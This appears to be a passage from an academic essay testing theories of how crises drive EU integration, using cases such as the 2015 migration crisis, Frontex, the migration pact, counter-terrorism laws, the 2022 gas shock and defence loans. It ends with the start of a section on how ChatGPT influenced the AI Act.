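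Hooghe and Marks (2019), in *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century*, describe this process as starting with a mismatch between existing institutions and a problem that crosses borders, as neofunctionalists also do. Officials, ministers and lobbyists may then settle the problem quietly. But if a party raises it with voters, national identity can become a constraint. Over time the conflict changes party politics, as nationalist parties grow and governing parties find it harder to compromise in Brussels.

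After a shock, the theory predicts that governments will refuse to transfer power to the EU once voters see the issue as a matter of identity, even if refusing has serious consequences. Governments may still act through technical bodies that attract less attention, as Hooghe and Marks think they did in the euro crisis. Integration can also reverse, not just stall, which is hard to explain with failing forward.

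Andrew Moravcsik, a leading intergovernmentalist, objects that this public conflict has little effect on policy. Hooghe and Marks (2019), in *What the rise of radical nationalism tells us about the debate*, reply that radical nationalism has had a marked impact on the EU and that Moravcsik's theory does little to explain it.

### Crisis routines and emergency rule

EU policy traditionally starts with long analysis and consultation, and officials build support for a proposal before anyone decides on it. Rhinard (2019), in *The Crisisification of Policy-making in the European Union*, finds that the EU's day-to-day work now also includes methods that prioritize detecting the next crisis early. He calls this shift "crisisification."

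One example is the Integrated Political Crisis Response, which the Council's presidency uses to bring governments and EU institutions together and circulate a common picture of events. Successive presidencies activated it over migration in autumn 2015 and later over Covid-19 and the invasion of Ukraine. It gives nobody power over a government. On the crisisification view, a shock should produce more arrangements of this kind, such as alert systems, emergency meetings and task forces that stay in place when the emergency ends.

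Such routines can still matter. In *What Crises Leave Behind*, Rhinard proposes measuring how firmly they take hold by their depth (how far they alter networks, decision-making and organisations), their spread to other policy fields and their persistence after the event. Routines can take hold when legislators write them into law, among other ways. But a routine can score well on all three measures and still bind nobody, and it then still counts as added process under the four-part test.

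In *Emergency Europe*, the political theorist Jonathan White (2015) defines emergency politics as a way of governing in which leaders break with established procedures or norms and justify it by an exceptional threat. He worries that such politics rests on "necessity rather than consent". Some theorists accept such measures if they are temporary, only restore what existed before and leave the people who use them answerable to voters. White is mainly concerned with measures that break these limits. The leading example is the Fiscal Compact, a permanent measure that governments justified by the threat of the euro's collapse.

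White objects that some measures meant to be temporary last without a proper public debate, which is awkward for the view that crises leave only temporary measures. Sceptics can still use another part of his argument. In *Politics of last resort*, White (2019) sees emergency rule as a symptom of weak executives, and adds that it provokes imitation, as populists and others claim a right to disobey on grounds of necessity. So after a shock one would expect a few leaders to improvise outside the usual procedures, and some governments then to defy what the others decided.

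Kreuder-Sonnen and White distinguish four forms of emergency politics by who practises it: EU institutions, groups of governments acting together, single states acting against common rules, and governments at home. All four occurred in the migration crisis. *Crisis Policymaking in the EU* (Kriesi 2024) finds that executives dominated EU decisions in both that crisis and the pandemic. It is less clear whether citizens mind. *Who is afraid of emergency politics?*, a study of public opinion during the pandemic, notes that critics of emergency politics had not asked citizens whether they felt disempowered.

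### The quota of 160,000

Asylum applications in the EU rose from 260,000 in 2010 to 627,000 in 2014, and reached about 1.3 million in each of the next two years, according to Hooghe and Marks. Under the Dublin rules, the country where asylum seekers first enter the EU normally has to process their claims. This suited northern governments while numbers were small. In the summer of 2015 Italy and Greece stopped vetting everyone who arrived and let many travel north. In August Germany suspended the Dublin rules for Syrians, and three weeks later it brought back checks on its border with Austria.

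In September 2015 the Council adopted two decisions to move 160,000 asylum seekers, most of them from Italy and Greece, to other member states within two years. It used Article 78(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, an emergency clause for sudden inflows of migrants. Like Article 122, this clause lets the Council act by qualified majority, but it also requires the Council to consult the Parliament. On the larger decision, covering 120,000 people, ministers outvoted the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Governments usually avoid outvoting each other on subjects this sensitive.

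Member states relocated about 35,000 people, a little over a fifth of the target. Hungary and Poland took nobody, and the Czech Republic took 12. Refusals were only part of the reason for the shortfall. To be eligible, people had to come from nationalities whose asylum claims succeeded at least 75% of the time. Registration in Greece and Italy was slow, and the target included 54,000 places meant to relieve Hungary, which did not want the help.

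Hungary and Slovakia asked the Court of Justice to annul the larger decision. In September 2017 the Court dismissed their case, accepting that the Council could adopt temporary measures of this kind by majority vote and without an ordinary law. The Commission then sued Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. In April 2020 the Court ruled that all three had broken EU law and rejected their argument that public security excused them. But the scheme had expired two and a half years earlier, so the judgment led to no relocations, and the three governments paid no fine.

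The quota therefore created a binding duty but fails the four-part test. The Commission could enforce the duty only through a procedure that took longer than the two-year scheme, and nothing remained after the scheme ended. Emergency law in general carries this risk, because a legal duty that expires early gives a reluctant government a good reason to wait.

The refusals alone do not prove postfunctionalism. Hooghe and Marks acknowledge that a government with few arrivals had an interest in refusing whatever the others did, and intergovernmentalism can explain that without identity politics. Better evidence comes from countries where the public was at first welcoming. By autumn 2015 immigration was the top issue in most member states, and nationalist parties were gaining support. By March 2016 Germany had passed a more restrictive asylum law, Austria had capped the number of claims, and Sweden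 had brought back border checks and cut support for refugees. Those countries had received many people, so the strain on their services may explain part of the change. Hooghe and Marks think electoral pressure was decisive, and in Germany the new law came as the government's popularity was collapsing.

### Temporary checks, a stalled reform and a deal with Turkey

Several governments followed Germany in bringing back checks at borders inside the Schengen area, where people normally travel without showing a passport. Schengen law allowed such checks only for limited periods, but governments kept renewing them. In April 2022 the Court ruled in an Austrian case that a state cannot go beyond six months unless it faces a new threat. Austria and other states continued their checks. Lehne found in October 2022 that Schengen was still not fully working again. In 2024 the EU changed the law to allow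 checks for up to two years, with extensions in exceptional cases. In late 2025 Germany, Austria, France, Denmark and Sweden were all still checking travellers at some internal borders.

These checks have lasted longer than any other "temporary" measure of the crisis, and they returned control to national governments. The four-part test covers only new EU powers, so it cannot be used to detect a shift of power back to member states. Postfunctionalism can account for such a shift because it allows for disintegration.

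The attempt to repair the Dublin rules failed. In May 2016 the Commission proposed that once a country had received well over its fair share of asylum seekers, new applicants should automatically go to other countries. A government that refused to take them would pay €250,000 per person. The Parliament wanted to go further and abandon the first-entry principle. The governments never agreed on a position, and in 2020 the Commission withdrew its proposal. Two years later Lehne still described the Dublin system as broken and the EU as vulnerable to another wave of arrivals.

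Arrivals fell mostly because of a deal with a country outside the EU. On 18 March 2016, EU leaders and Turkey announced that Turkey would take back people who crossed irregularly to the Greek islands. For each Syrian it took back, the EU would resettle another from Turkey, and it promised up to €6 billion for refugees there. Sea arrivals in Greece fell from more than 850,000 in 2015 to about 30,000 in 2017. The deal was not the only cause, since Austria and the Balkan states had already begun to close the route north, but Lehne calls it crucial.

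The deal is also a clear case of what White describes. The leaders published it as a press statement, and the Parliament never voted on it as an agreement. When three asylum seekers challenged it, the EU's General Court ruled in February 2017 that it had no power to review the deal, because the member states had concluded it as individual governments and no EU institution had done so. An arrangement that changed Europe's asylum system more than any law of the period was therefore not legally an act of the EU. No court could enforce it, and in 2020 Turkey stopped taking people back.

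### Frontex

The sceptics have the better of the argument so far, but the EU's border agency, Frontex, is harder for them to explain. It began work in 2005 as a small body that coordinated national border guards. In December 2015 the Commission proposed a much stronger agency, and the law took effect in October 2016. A second law, in 2019, gave Frontex a standing corps that should reach 10,000 officers by 2027. Its officers wear an EU uniform and can check documents, refuse entry and carry weapons. Frontex's budget rose from about €140 million in 2015 to more than €900 million in 2024, and its staff grew from about 300 to more than 2,000.

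Frontex meets all four conditions for lasting institutional change, and there is good evidence that the crisis caused the change. The Commission suggested a European corps of border guards in 2002, but governments rejected the idea and settled for a coordinating agency. After 2015, enough of them dropped their opposition. The sequence fits the failing-forward cycle, since the stronger agency is still incomplete.

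The limits on Frontex show how much power the governments kept. Its officers work under the command of the host country. Only 3,000 of the 10,000 are meant to be the agency's own staff, and the rest come from national forces, most of them on short postings. In 2015 the Commission also wanted the right to send guards to a country that was failing to control its border, even against that country's will. The law that governments accepted lets the Council order such a mission, but if the country refuses, the main remedy is for other states to bring back checks on their borders with it. Lehne concludes that the EU's strengthened agencies still lack the executive powers to guarantee effective control of the external border.

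Postfunctionalists can fit Frontex into their account, because nationalist voters wanted the outer border guarded. If so, the theory must make a narrower prediction than resistance to every transfer of power. Voters who care about national identity may accept a stronger EU agency if it keeps foreigners out, but resist one that distributes them among countries.

### The migration pact, nine years later

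The Parliament and the Council adopted the Pact on Migration and Asylum, a package of ten laws, in spring 2024 over the opposition of Hungary and Poland. It has applied since 12 June 2026. Border authorities must screen new arrivals within seven days. *What to know about the EU's new rules on migration and asylum* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, explains that applicants from countries the EU considers safe go through a faster procedure and that rejected applicants automatically receive an order to leave. The first-entry principle survives in modified form. To compensate, the other governments must help countries under pressure each year, but they can choose between taking in asylum seekers, paying, and sending staff and equipment.

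On paper the pact creates binding duties, with bodies to enforce them and money to carry them out. It cannot meet the five-year condition before June 2031. Its first months were poor. The Commission admitted that no country was fully ready on the starting date. The pact led to only 1,283 relocations in 2026, according to Euronews' *EU migration pact delivers just 1,283 asylum relocations in first year* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Pact on migration and asylum* (2026) records that ministers agreed on the contributions for 2027 on 3 December 2026. They set relocations at 11,000, according to Euronews' *EU cuts asylum relocation pledges, leaving frontline countries with less support* (2026), compared with the law's reference figure of 30,000 a year.

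Exemptions reduce the burden further. The Brussels Times' *EU to finalise migration solidarity pool as six nations seek exemptions* (2026) reports that Cyprus, Greece, Italy and Spain can draw on the pool in 2027 and need not carry out their own pledges while drawing on it. Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia and Poland got deductions because migration in recent years has already strained them. Ten of the 27 member states therefore have some form of relief. Poland, which took nobody under the 2015 quota, will neither take anyone nor pay, according to Euronews' *EU-Einigung* (2026).

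This time, however, Poland has a legal exemption, so it does not need to defy the law. Whether that is progress depends on the pact's aim. The pact has hardly done better than the quota at sharing out asylum seekers, though it may have a chance of lasting if it was meant to replace open defiance with rules that every government can live with. But Poland has also suspended the right to claim asylum at its border with Belarus since early 2025, and it keeps extending the measure, which it introduced as temporary.

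Hungary's case suggests that enforcement can work where a duty does not expire. In 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million for each day it kept breaking EU asylum rules. Péter Magyar, Hungary's new prime minister, still refuses to take in migrants but has said the country will bring its asylum procedures into line with them to end the daily fine.

It is unclear how much of the pact resulted from the 2015 crisis. Five of its ten laws began as proposals that the Commission wrote in 2016 in response to the crisis, and the annual solidarity pool is recognisably a weaker version of the quota. But the 2016 package failed, and the Commission started again with a new design in September 2020. Arrivals rose again in 2023, to their highest level since 2016, and the Parliament wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024. By then, several governments, including Italy's,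 also cared more about fast border procedures than about quotas.

The shock of 2015 probably explains why the subject stayed on the agenda and why reform became a bargain over solidarity, but it explains much less about the date or the terms. The other governments outvoted Hungary, as they had in 2015, and this time Poland too, but on a text that let each government choose how to contribute. The pact therefore counts against the claim that migration crises produce nothing lasting, but it is weak evidence that a crisis can push through a transfer of power that governments resist. Five years would have been too soon to conclude that the 2015 shock had changed nothing, which gives a rough idea of how long to wait before judging other shocks.

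### What procedure is good for

Governments choose procedure partly because a strategy or a voluntary scheme lets every leader claim a success. After a shock, voters expect their leaders to do something, and a summit that ends without an agreed text looks like a failure.

The June 2018 EU summit illustrates this. The reform of the Dublin rules had stalled, Italy was refusing to let rescue ships dock, and a migration dispute threatened Merkel's coalition. After overnight talks, the leaders announced "controlled centres" where member states would process people rescued at sea, and asked officials to explore "disembarkation platforms" outside the EU. Participation in the centres was voluntary. Italy could say that others had accepted some responsibility, the central European governments could say that they had avoided quotas, and Merkel's coalition survived. No government opened a centre, and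 no country outside the EU agreed to host a platform.

Such compromises do harm beyond the wasted effort. Lehne points out that urgency sometimes produces poor solutions, which then become permanent because the pressure for change has gone. The Turkey deal probably had this effect on the Dublin reform, which seemed less urgent once arrivals had fallen. This is roughly the reverse of failing forward, because the stopgap worked well enough to remove the reason for reform.

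The pattern varies by field. *Explaining the transformations of law*, a comparison of three policy areas, observes that soft norms have been supplementing and sometimes replacing hard law, and that the EU's overlapping crises reinforced this trend. It also notes that rules on economic governance and cybersecurity became stricter while governments were suspending Schengen rules.

Defenders of crisis routines reply that these routines build capacity for the next emergency. The best evidence is a directive the EU passed in 2001, after the wars in the former Yugoslavia, which allowed the Council to give people fleeing a war immediate protection without individual asylum procedures. The Council did not use it for more than twenty years, and by the fifth anniversary it would have failed the four-part test. In March 2022, eight days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council activated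 it by unanimous vote, and more than four million people have since received protection under it.

A system prepared in advance can therefore matter a great deal, and a test with a five-year limit will sometimes rule it out too early. But the directive, unlike most crisis routines, was a binding law with a power that the Council could activate. The Integrated Political Crisis Response can bring governments together sooner and give them the same figures, but they remain as free to refuse as before. Even the directive depended on agreement, and the Council did not activate it in 2015, although it was already in force.

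## The view that the kind of crisis decides the outcome

The temporary protection directive was the same law in 2015 and 2022, so the difference was the crisis. A third group of scholars therefore compares crises and looks for the features that make lasting institutional change more likely.

### Two similar crises with different results

Schimmelfennig made the most direct comparison, between the euro crisis and the migration crisis of 2015. He used a "most similar" design, which pairs two cases that are alike in almost everything except their outcome. Features that both cases share cannot explain why the outcomes differed, so the cause probably lies in the few features they don't share.

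The euro and migration crises had a lot in common. Both began outside the EU, one in the American mortgage market and the other in wars and repression in the Middle East. Each hit a flagship project of the 1990s that governments had left unfinished because they wanted to keep control of taxation or borders. Governments then fought over how to share the burden. In the euro crisis, Germany, Austria, Finland and the Netherlands tried to limit their liabilities, while France and the southern states wanted bigger rescue funds. In the migration crisis, the countries where people arrived or hoped to settle called for relocation, and the countries along the route or away from it refused.

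Politicisation was high in both the euro crisis and the migration crisis, meaning that European policy became more prominent, drew in more people and divided them more sharply. Economic worries topped the EU's opinion surveys during the euro crisis, as immigration did in autumn 2015. Trust in the EU fell towards record lows both times, and Eurosceptic parties gained support. Postfunctionalism would predict little integration in either case, but the euro area created a rescue fund and a banking union. Schimmelfennig concludes that politicisation was too similar in the two crises to explain their different outcomes.

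Failure would have cost far more in the euro crisis than in the Schengen crisis. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS estimated that leaving the euro would cost a weaker member 40–50% of its GDP in the first year, and a strong one like Germany 20–25%. The most pessimistic studies of a Europe without Schengen put the loss at about 0.2% of GDP a year. The UBS figures are rough and can't be checked unless a country leaves, but even if they were ten times too high, the gap would still be wide.

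This difference changed the bargaining. In the euro crisis, governments were playing what game theorists call chicken, in which two drivers head for each other, each wanting the other to swerve but fearing a collision most of all. Creditors and debtors delayed until a default was close, then made a deal. Bond markets kept up the pressure by raising the interest rates that weak governments had to pay. In the migration crisis, countries off the main routes could manage without a deal. Refugees could not put comparable pressure on governments, and even small Balkan states could protect themselves by building a fence or busing people to the next border.

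The EU's existing capacity also differed between the two crises, though Schimmelfennig gives this less weight. The ECB was independent, had its own resources and could calm the markets without anyone's approval. Frontex and the EU's asylum office had neither the powers nor the money to make up for an overwhelmed Greek administration, let alone overrule a government. The law also made it easy to retreat from Schengen but hard to retreat from the euro. Schengen's rules let states bring back border checks temporarily, but there is no procedure for leaving the euro without leaving the EU.

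Other scholars explain the contrast differently. According to Schimmelfennig's later draft of the same study, Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse attribute it to the nature and sequence of politicisation, and Berthold Rittberger and colleagues to the interests and bargaining positions of the states. The objection about politicisation has some force, because two subjects can be equally prominent and still divide people differently. Leaders can settle a dispute about bailouts with money and conditions more easily than a dispute about who may live in a country. The intergovernmental account is closer to Schimmelfennig's. It takes as given that governments wanted to save the euro, and he adds that they wanted to because earlier integration had tied their banks together.

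The results may also differ less than he thought. In 2017 he wrote that the expansion of Frontex had brought more money and staff but no new supranational powers, but the EU created the agency's standing corps two years later.

### Shared and uneven pressure

Genschel and Jachtenfuchs (2017), in *From market integration to core state powers*, see the Schengen and euro crises as more alike than different. Both involved core state powers, the basic tools of a state such as its money, police and borders. Integrating these is harder than removing trade barriers, because one government's gain is often another's loss, the policies need a central budget or force to work, and voters care about them. Schengen and the euro both lacked such central capacity, and in both crises governments pushed part of the adjustment onto outsiders. Genschel and Jachtenfuchs's *Bellicist Integration. War, crisis and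 core state powers* also traces some of the EU's deepest crises to core state powers, beginning with the failed defence community of the 1950s.

Ferrara and Kriesi (2022), in *Crisis pressures and European integration*, widen the comparison to four crises and sort them by whether the EU already had strong powers in the field and whether the pressure fell on all member states alike. EU institutions can act on their own where they have strong powers, but otherwise national leaders handle the crisis at summits. Uneven pressure sets national identities against one another, while shared pressure makes it easier to see other countries as fellow victims.

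| Crisis | EU powers in the field | Pressure on member states | How decisions went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | Strong | Uneven | Governments deadlocked and the ECB stepped in |
| Migration | Weak | Uneven | Governments deadlocked and nobody could step in |
| Brexit | Strong | Shared | The Commission led, with broad agreement |
| Covid-19 | Weak | Shared | Governments led and agreed within months |

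Covid-19 is the most interesting case because the EU had weak powers but achieved a large result. On 25 March 2020 nine leaders wrote to the president of the European Council that the pandemic was "a symmetric external shock, for which no country bears responsibility". Debt had divided north and south for a decade, and a disease that threatened everyone made it easier to share the debt. Ferrara and Kriesi also draw on the economist Waltraud Schelkle, who points out that countries gain most from insuring one another when misfortune strikes them at different times, but that this is also when the lucky ones ask why they should pay.

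The classification of crises depends on where pressure falls at the start. Ferrara and Kriesi acknowledge that a crisis can at first hurt some countries more than others and end up hurting them all if they are closely linked, as in the euro crisis. Seen this way, their findings fit Schimmelfennig's fairly well, since fear of contagion led Germany to rescue Greece.

Their framework explains how the EU makes decisions during a crisis but, as they acknowledge, leaves long-term results to later research. Brexit shows why this limit is important. The 27 remaining governments were remarkably united, but their unity led to hardly any new EU powers.

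### Six conditions

This research and the theories it tests suggest six conditions under which an external shock is more likely to lead to lasting institutional change.

1. The costs last, and most member states share them. Schimmelfennig shows the effect of high and continuing costs, and Ferrara and Kriesi the effect of sharing them.
2. Governments have no cheap national way out. This is Schimmelfennig's strongest finding, and it rests on the contrast between leaving the euro and closing a border.
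3. An EU body is already able to act. Both studies support this, with the ECB as the main example.
4. There is a usable legal basis or an open bill. Here the support is indirect. Ferrara and Kriesi show that existing EU powers shape the response, but they do not look at legal bases or pending proposals as such.
5. Governments agree on what went wrong. Niemann and Ioannou come closest to this with their requirement that leading politicians be convinced of the need to act, and the letter of the nine leaders is a good illustration. No comparative study here isolates it.
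6. Domestic politics allow it. Hooghe and Marks make the general case, and Ferrara and Kriesi find that uneven pressure inflames national identity. Schimmelfennig's comparison counts against giving it much independent weight.

The sixth condition can also work in the opposite direction, because an aroused public does not always hold governments back. Degner, in *Public Attention, Governmental Bargaining, and Supranational Activism*, compares the euro crisis with the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis of 1996 to 2002. He finds that public attention made reform urgent for governments and so created an opportunity for it. After BSE, the EU passed a general food law and set up the European Food Safety Authority, both in 2002. Consumers who feared beef wanted stricter rules, and few cared whether the rules came from Brussels.

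The conditions make change more or less likely, but not all of them have to be met. The EU set up its 2020 recovery fund without much of an existing body to build on, and the rescue of the euro began with pressure on only a handful of states.

### After terrorist attacks

None of these studies based its argument on terrorism, so terrorism is a useful test of the conditions. Attacks of a similar kind had very different consequences for EU law.

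On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Two weeks later, EU leaders created the post of Counter-Terrorism Coordinator and appointed Gijs de Vries, a former Dutch deputy interior minister. The coordinator works inside the Council's secretariat, reports on whether governments have carried out what they agreed, and suggests priorities, but cannot give orders to any police force or intelligence service. When de Vries left in March 2007, governments took about six months to appoint a successor, which suggests that they felt little need for the post.

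The post still exists, so added process can last for decades. Governments had an easy alternative to anything stronger (condition 2), because their intelligence services could keep sharing information with the partners they trusted. The legal basis for a stronger measure was also weak (condition 4). National security was a national matter, and since 2009 the EU treaty has stated that it is the sole responsibility of each member state. Austria proposed a common intelligence agency in early 2004, but the larger states were not interested.

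The leaders who met after Madrid also asked for rules on how long telephone and internet companies must keep records of their customers' communications. Four governments had drafted them by the end of April 2004, but the draft needed unanimity and made little progress. In July 2005 bombers killed 52 people in London. That September the Commission proposed a directive under the power to regulate the internal market, which did not require unanimity. The Parliament approved it twelve weeks later.

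The Data Retention Directive of 2006 obliged companies to store data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. It covered everybody, whether or not the police suspected them of anything. Ireland asked the Court of Justice to annul it, arguing that a law meant for catching criminals should not have been passed under market rules, and lost in 2009. But constitutional courts in Romania, Germany and the Czech Republic struck down the national laws that put it into effect. In April 2014 the Court of Justice declared the directive itself invalid, because it interfered with the privacy of practically the whole population without adequate limits. By 2025 the EU had no general replacement.

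The directive is a difficult case for the four-part test because it would have passed in 2011. It imposed binding duties, national police forces were using the data, companies and governments were paying for storage, and five years had gone by. It also shows that condition 4 has two parts, the legal basis and the content. The legal basis was good enough to get the law through quickly and survived Ireland's challenge, but the content did not survive a challenge based on fundamental rights. This was partly because the law was made so quickly, since twelve weeks is not much time to design safeguards for the data of several hundred million people.

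The directive on air passenger records took far longer to pass and has lasted better. The Commission first proposed such rules in 2007 and tried again in 2011. In April 2013 the Parliament's civil liberties committee rejected the bill by 30 votes to 25. Gunmen attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris in January 2015, and in November attackers killed 130 people in and around the city. Negotiators reached a deal within three weeks of the November attacks. The Parliament approved the directive by 461 votes to 179 in April 2016, three weeks after bombings in Brussels.

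The directive requires airlines to send booking data on flights into and out of the EU to a special police unit in each country, which screens it for signs of terrorism and serious crime. In 2022 the Court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. It ruled out, for example, keeping every passenger's data for the full five years the text allowed. The rules still stand in this tighter form more than ten years after their adoption.

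There is good evidence that the attacks caused this law to pass. The proposal was older than the attacks, but an institution that had blocked it changed its position, and the timing is hard to explain otherwise. Having a bill already open (condition 4) seems to have mattered most. Condition 2 was not met, because governments had a cheap national alternative, yet the EU still legislated. Britain already had its own passenger data system, France was building one, and the Commission had given 14 governments €50 million to set up theirs.

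One explanation follows from Genschel and Jachtenfuchs's work. The passenger records directive sets rules, and the units that use the data belong to national police forces. It moved no money or command to Brussels, so governments could accept it without being desperate. The conditions about cost and national alternatives probably matter most when a reform would hand over a budget or an operational power, and much less when it only requires every state to follow the same rules.

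### When Russia cut the gas

Russia supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, stopped deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria in April, and then to Finland and to companies in the Netherlands, Denmark and Germany. Over the summer it reduced flows through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, and in early September it shut the pipeline down. In late August the European benchmark price passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times its usual level before the crisis.

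The gas shock looks more like the euro crisis than the migration crisis. Spain and Portugal bought little Russian gas, but they traded on the same market, so the higher price reached them too. A country could not end the shortage by closing its border, and hoarding gas would have shut down its neighbours' factories and cut off the parts they supplied. The shock also fitted the wording of Article 122. Conditions 1 and 4 were therefore almost fully met, and the others partly met.

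The EU responded quickly. The Commission proposed on 20 July 2022 that every country cut its gas use by 15%, and the Council adopted the regulation on 5 August, over Hungary's objections. The target was voluntary unless the Council declared an alert. The Commission had wanted the power to declare an alert itself, but governments took that power for themselves and never used it. Demand still fell by about 18% over the first winter, though high prices and mild weather caused much of the drop.

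The Council then adopted more measures under Article 122. In October it capped the revenues of low-cost electricity producers and put a levy on the extra profits of oil, gas and coal companies. In December it introduced joint gas purchasing, faster permits for renewable energy and a ceiling on gas prices. The ceiling was never triggered and expired at the end of January 2025. The savings target, which governments could have made binding under the regulation, became a non-binding Council recommendation in March 2024.

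Some of the response lasted, and most of that went through the ordinary legislative procedure. A gas storage law requires governments to fill their storage to a set level before winter. The Commission proposed it in March 2022, it passed in only three months, and the EU has since extended it to the end of 2027. A 2024 law made joint purchasing permanent, but taking part is now voluntary. In January 2026, despite opposition from Hungary and Slovakia, the Council adopted a law that bans Russian gas in stages, ending with pipeline gas in autumn 2027.

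The ban is probably the most important of these, and it came almost four years after the shock. By 2024 the Russian share of EU gas imports had fallen to about 19%, which made a ban much cheaper than it would have been in 2022. This is nearly the reverse of condition 1, because high costs led to the emergency measures and the permanent rule came after costs had fallen.

Richer states could also spend heavily on their own protection. In September 2022 Germany announced a €200 billion package to shield its households and companies, and poorer governments complained that they could not match it. EU governments did not agree on new joint borrowing for energy, although they had agreed to borrow jointly for the recovery fund only two years earlier. The gas crisis therefore led to common rules but very little joint funding.

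### Weapons and defence loans

The EU started from a much weaker position in defence. The treaties keep military operations out of the EU budget and require unanimity for most defence decisions. Nearly all member states relied on NATO, which in practice meant the United States. This gave them an easy alternative to acting through the EU for as long as the United States was willing to protect them.

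Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, EU governments jointly financed lethal arms for the first time. They used the European Peace Facility, a fund they had set up outside the EU budget in 2021, to reimburse one another for weapons sent to Ukraine. But each payment needed every government's agreement, and from 2023 Hungary held up payments that grew to about €6.6 billion.

Joint purchasing came more slowly and on a small scale. In March 2023 governments promised Ukraine a million artillery shells within a year, but delivered about half on time. Later that year, one short-term law put €500 million into ammunition factories and another put €300 million into purchases by groups of at least three countries. The Commission had also asked for the power to make factories prioritise urgent orders, but governments and the Parliament removed it. Both laws had expired by the end of 2025, and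 a €1.5 billion programme that runs until 2027 replaced them.

Schimmelfennig (2025), in *War and Boundary Formation*, argues that the EU responded to the war in Ukraine mainly by drawing a clearer boundary around its community and gradually bringing Ukraine inside it, without building matching capacity. The evidence up to early 2025 supports this. The EU made Ukraine a candidate for membership four months after the invasion and imposed sanctions on an unprecedented scale, while the money for arms stayed small or outside the EU budget. Karjalainen and Iso-Markku (2026), in *The Enlarging EU as a Security Actor*, find that the war is also changing what the EU does for its neighbours' security and how it justifies this.

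In early March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine for about a week. The day after the suspension began, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the plan that led to the SAFE loans. The war was three years old by then and the threat had stayed roughly constant, but the American guarantee, which offered a way out, had become less reliable. This is the best evidence for condition 2 outside the euro crisis. It also affects what counts as the shock, because SAFE was a response to American actions at least as much as to Russian ones.

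SAFE loans run for up to 45 years, and at least 65% of the cost of the equipment must come from Europe or Ukraine. Nineteen states applied, and Poland got the largest share, about €43.7 billion. Germany did not apply. It could borrow as cheaply on its own, and in March 2025 it had changed its constitution to allow more defence spending. The state with the most money could therefore still fund its defence nationally, which helps to explain why SAFE offers no grants. The Commission can lend under SAFE until the end of 2030. Like NextGenerationEU, the scheme may still be in use after five years but have little lasting effect other than debt.

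*European Integration and the War in Ukraine* (Börzel, 2023) questions whether more capacity would help. Börzel argues that research on the EU does not necessarily show that giving it more powers makes it more powerful, because the trouble lies in governments that put national interests ahead of shared goals. She notes that member states were remarkably united behind Ukraine even though each kept its veto. Later events support her only in part. Member states stayed united through the first year, but Hungary's veto over the peace fund came soon after, and the EU later had to use Article 122 to freeze Russian assets without risking a veto.

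### Too few crises, and conditions fitted afterwards

Six conditions that can each hold or fail make 64 combinations. The EU has had perhaps ten large crises since 2001, so most combinations have never occurred, and no comparison can cleanly separate the effects of individual conditions. Schimmelfennig's design avoids this problem by holding most things constant, but it rests on two cases. Ferrara and Kriesi have one case for each of their four categories. They chose those cases because they fitted the categories well, and present them as illustrations rather than a test.

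Adding cases does less to test this view than it seems to. Degner's BSE case is useful because it concerns consumer safety rather than money or borders. Nicoli's sample adds many episodes, but all are from the euro crisis. The crises also influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent crises would. Memories of the euro crisis shaped the choices made in 2020, and SAFE copied the back-to-back loans that the Commission had made under SURE.

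The other objection is that someone who already knows the result can always find a condition that was missing. Hooghe and Marks concede that the main theories of integration are "flexible bodies of thought that resist decisive falsification". Ferrara and Kriesi take this as a reason to combine the theories. Combining them may worsen the problem, because a framework that applies each of four theories to the crises it suits is harder to refute than any one of them.

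Some of the conditions are less prone to this problem than others. Within weeks of a shock, observers can check whether a bill is pending, which treaty article applies, what an EU body may do and what a national alternative would cost. It is much easier to judge whether governments agree on the diagnosis, and whether their voters will let them act, after they have acted or failed to act. Conditions 5 and 6 are therefore less reliable explanations, particularly when they are the only conditions that differ between a success and a failure.

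The conditions fit the security cases only partly. They are consistent with the weak response on intelligence and the small sums for arms before 2025, but they imply more common money in the gas crisis than there was. The passenger records directive contradicts condition 2. Distinguishing between rules and resources resolves the contradiction, but that distinction was added after the fact, and the next case of this kind could contradict it.

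A fairer test would record the state of all six conditions soon after a shock, along with the results that would prove them wrong. If a shock met every condition but had produced only strategies after five years, that would be strong evidence against them. It would also be strong evidence against them if governments had an easy national alternative but still gave an EU body its own money or command.

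## Did earlier shocks change EU law on AI?

Four shocks since 2022 have directly affected EU policy on AI. They can be tested in the same way as the older crises, except that the five-year condition cannot yet be judged for any of them. The EU was already working on AI rules when each shock came, so some of what followed each one would have happened anyway.

### ChatGPT and the rules for general-purpose models

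When the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the EU had no AI law in force, but it had been negotiating the AI Act for nineteen months. The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by what they were for. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that a system with no specific purpose is hard to place in such a scheme. ChatGPT was such a system, and by January 2023 an estimated 100 million people a month were using it.

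*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) finds that ChatGPT caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes in the Act. The changes were significant, but governments had been arguing about general-purpose systems since late 2021, according to *AI Act and Open Source*, a record of the negotiations by the think tank Open Future. Slovenia, then chairing the Council, wanted to leave these systems out unless they were put to a high-risk use. France chaired next and proposed the opposite. In May 2022 ministries were already discussing a French text with duties for these systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Czech presidency kept the duties but left the Commission to specify them later, after an impact assessment. Governments adopted that version on 6 December 2022,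 the date of the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), six days after ChatGPT's release. The text on general-purpose systems had not changed since September.

The Parliament moved much further. Its lead negotiators' first draft, in spring 2022, contained nothing on general-purpose AI. The position it adopted in June 2023 put duties on the developers of the underlying models, however those models were later used. Briganti Dini (2025), in *The EU's Response to the Fragmented Emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes much of the difference between the Commission's and the Parliament's drafts to ChatGPT. The paper adds that the Italian data protection authority's temporary ban on the chatbot alerted other governments to the privacy problems.

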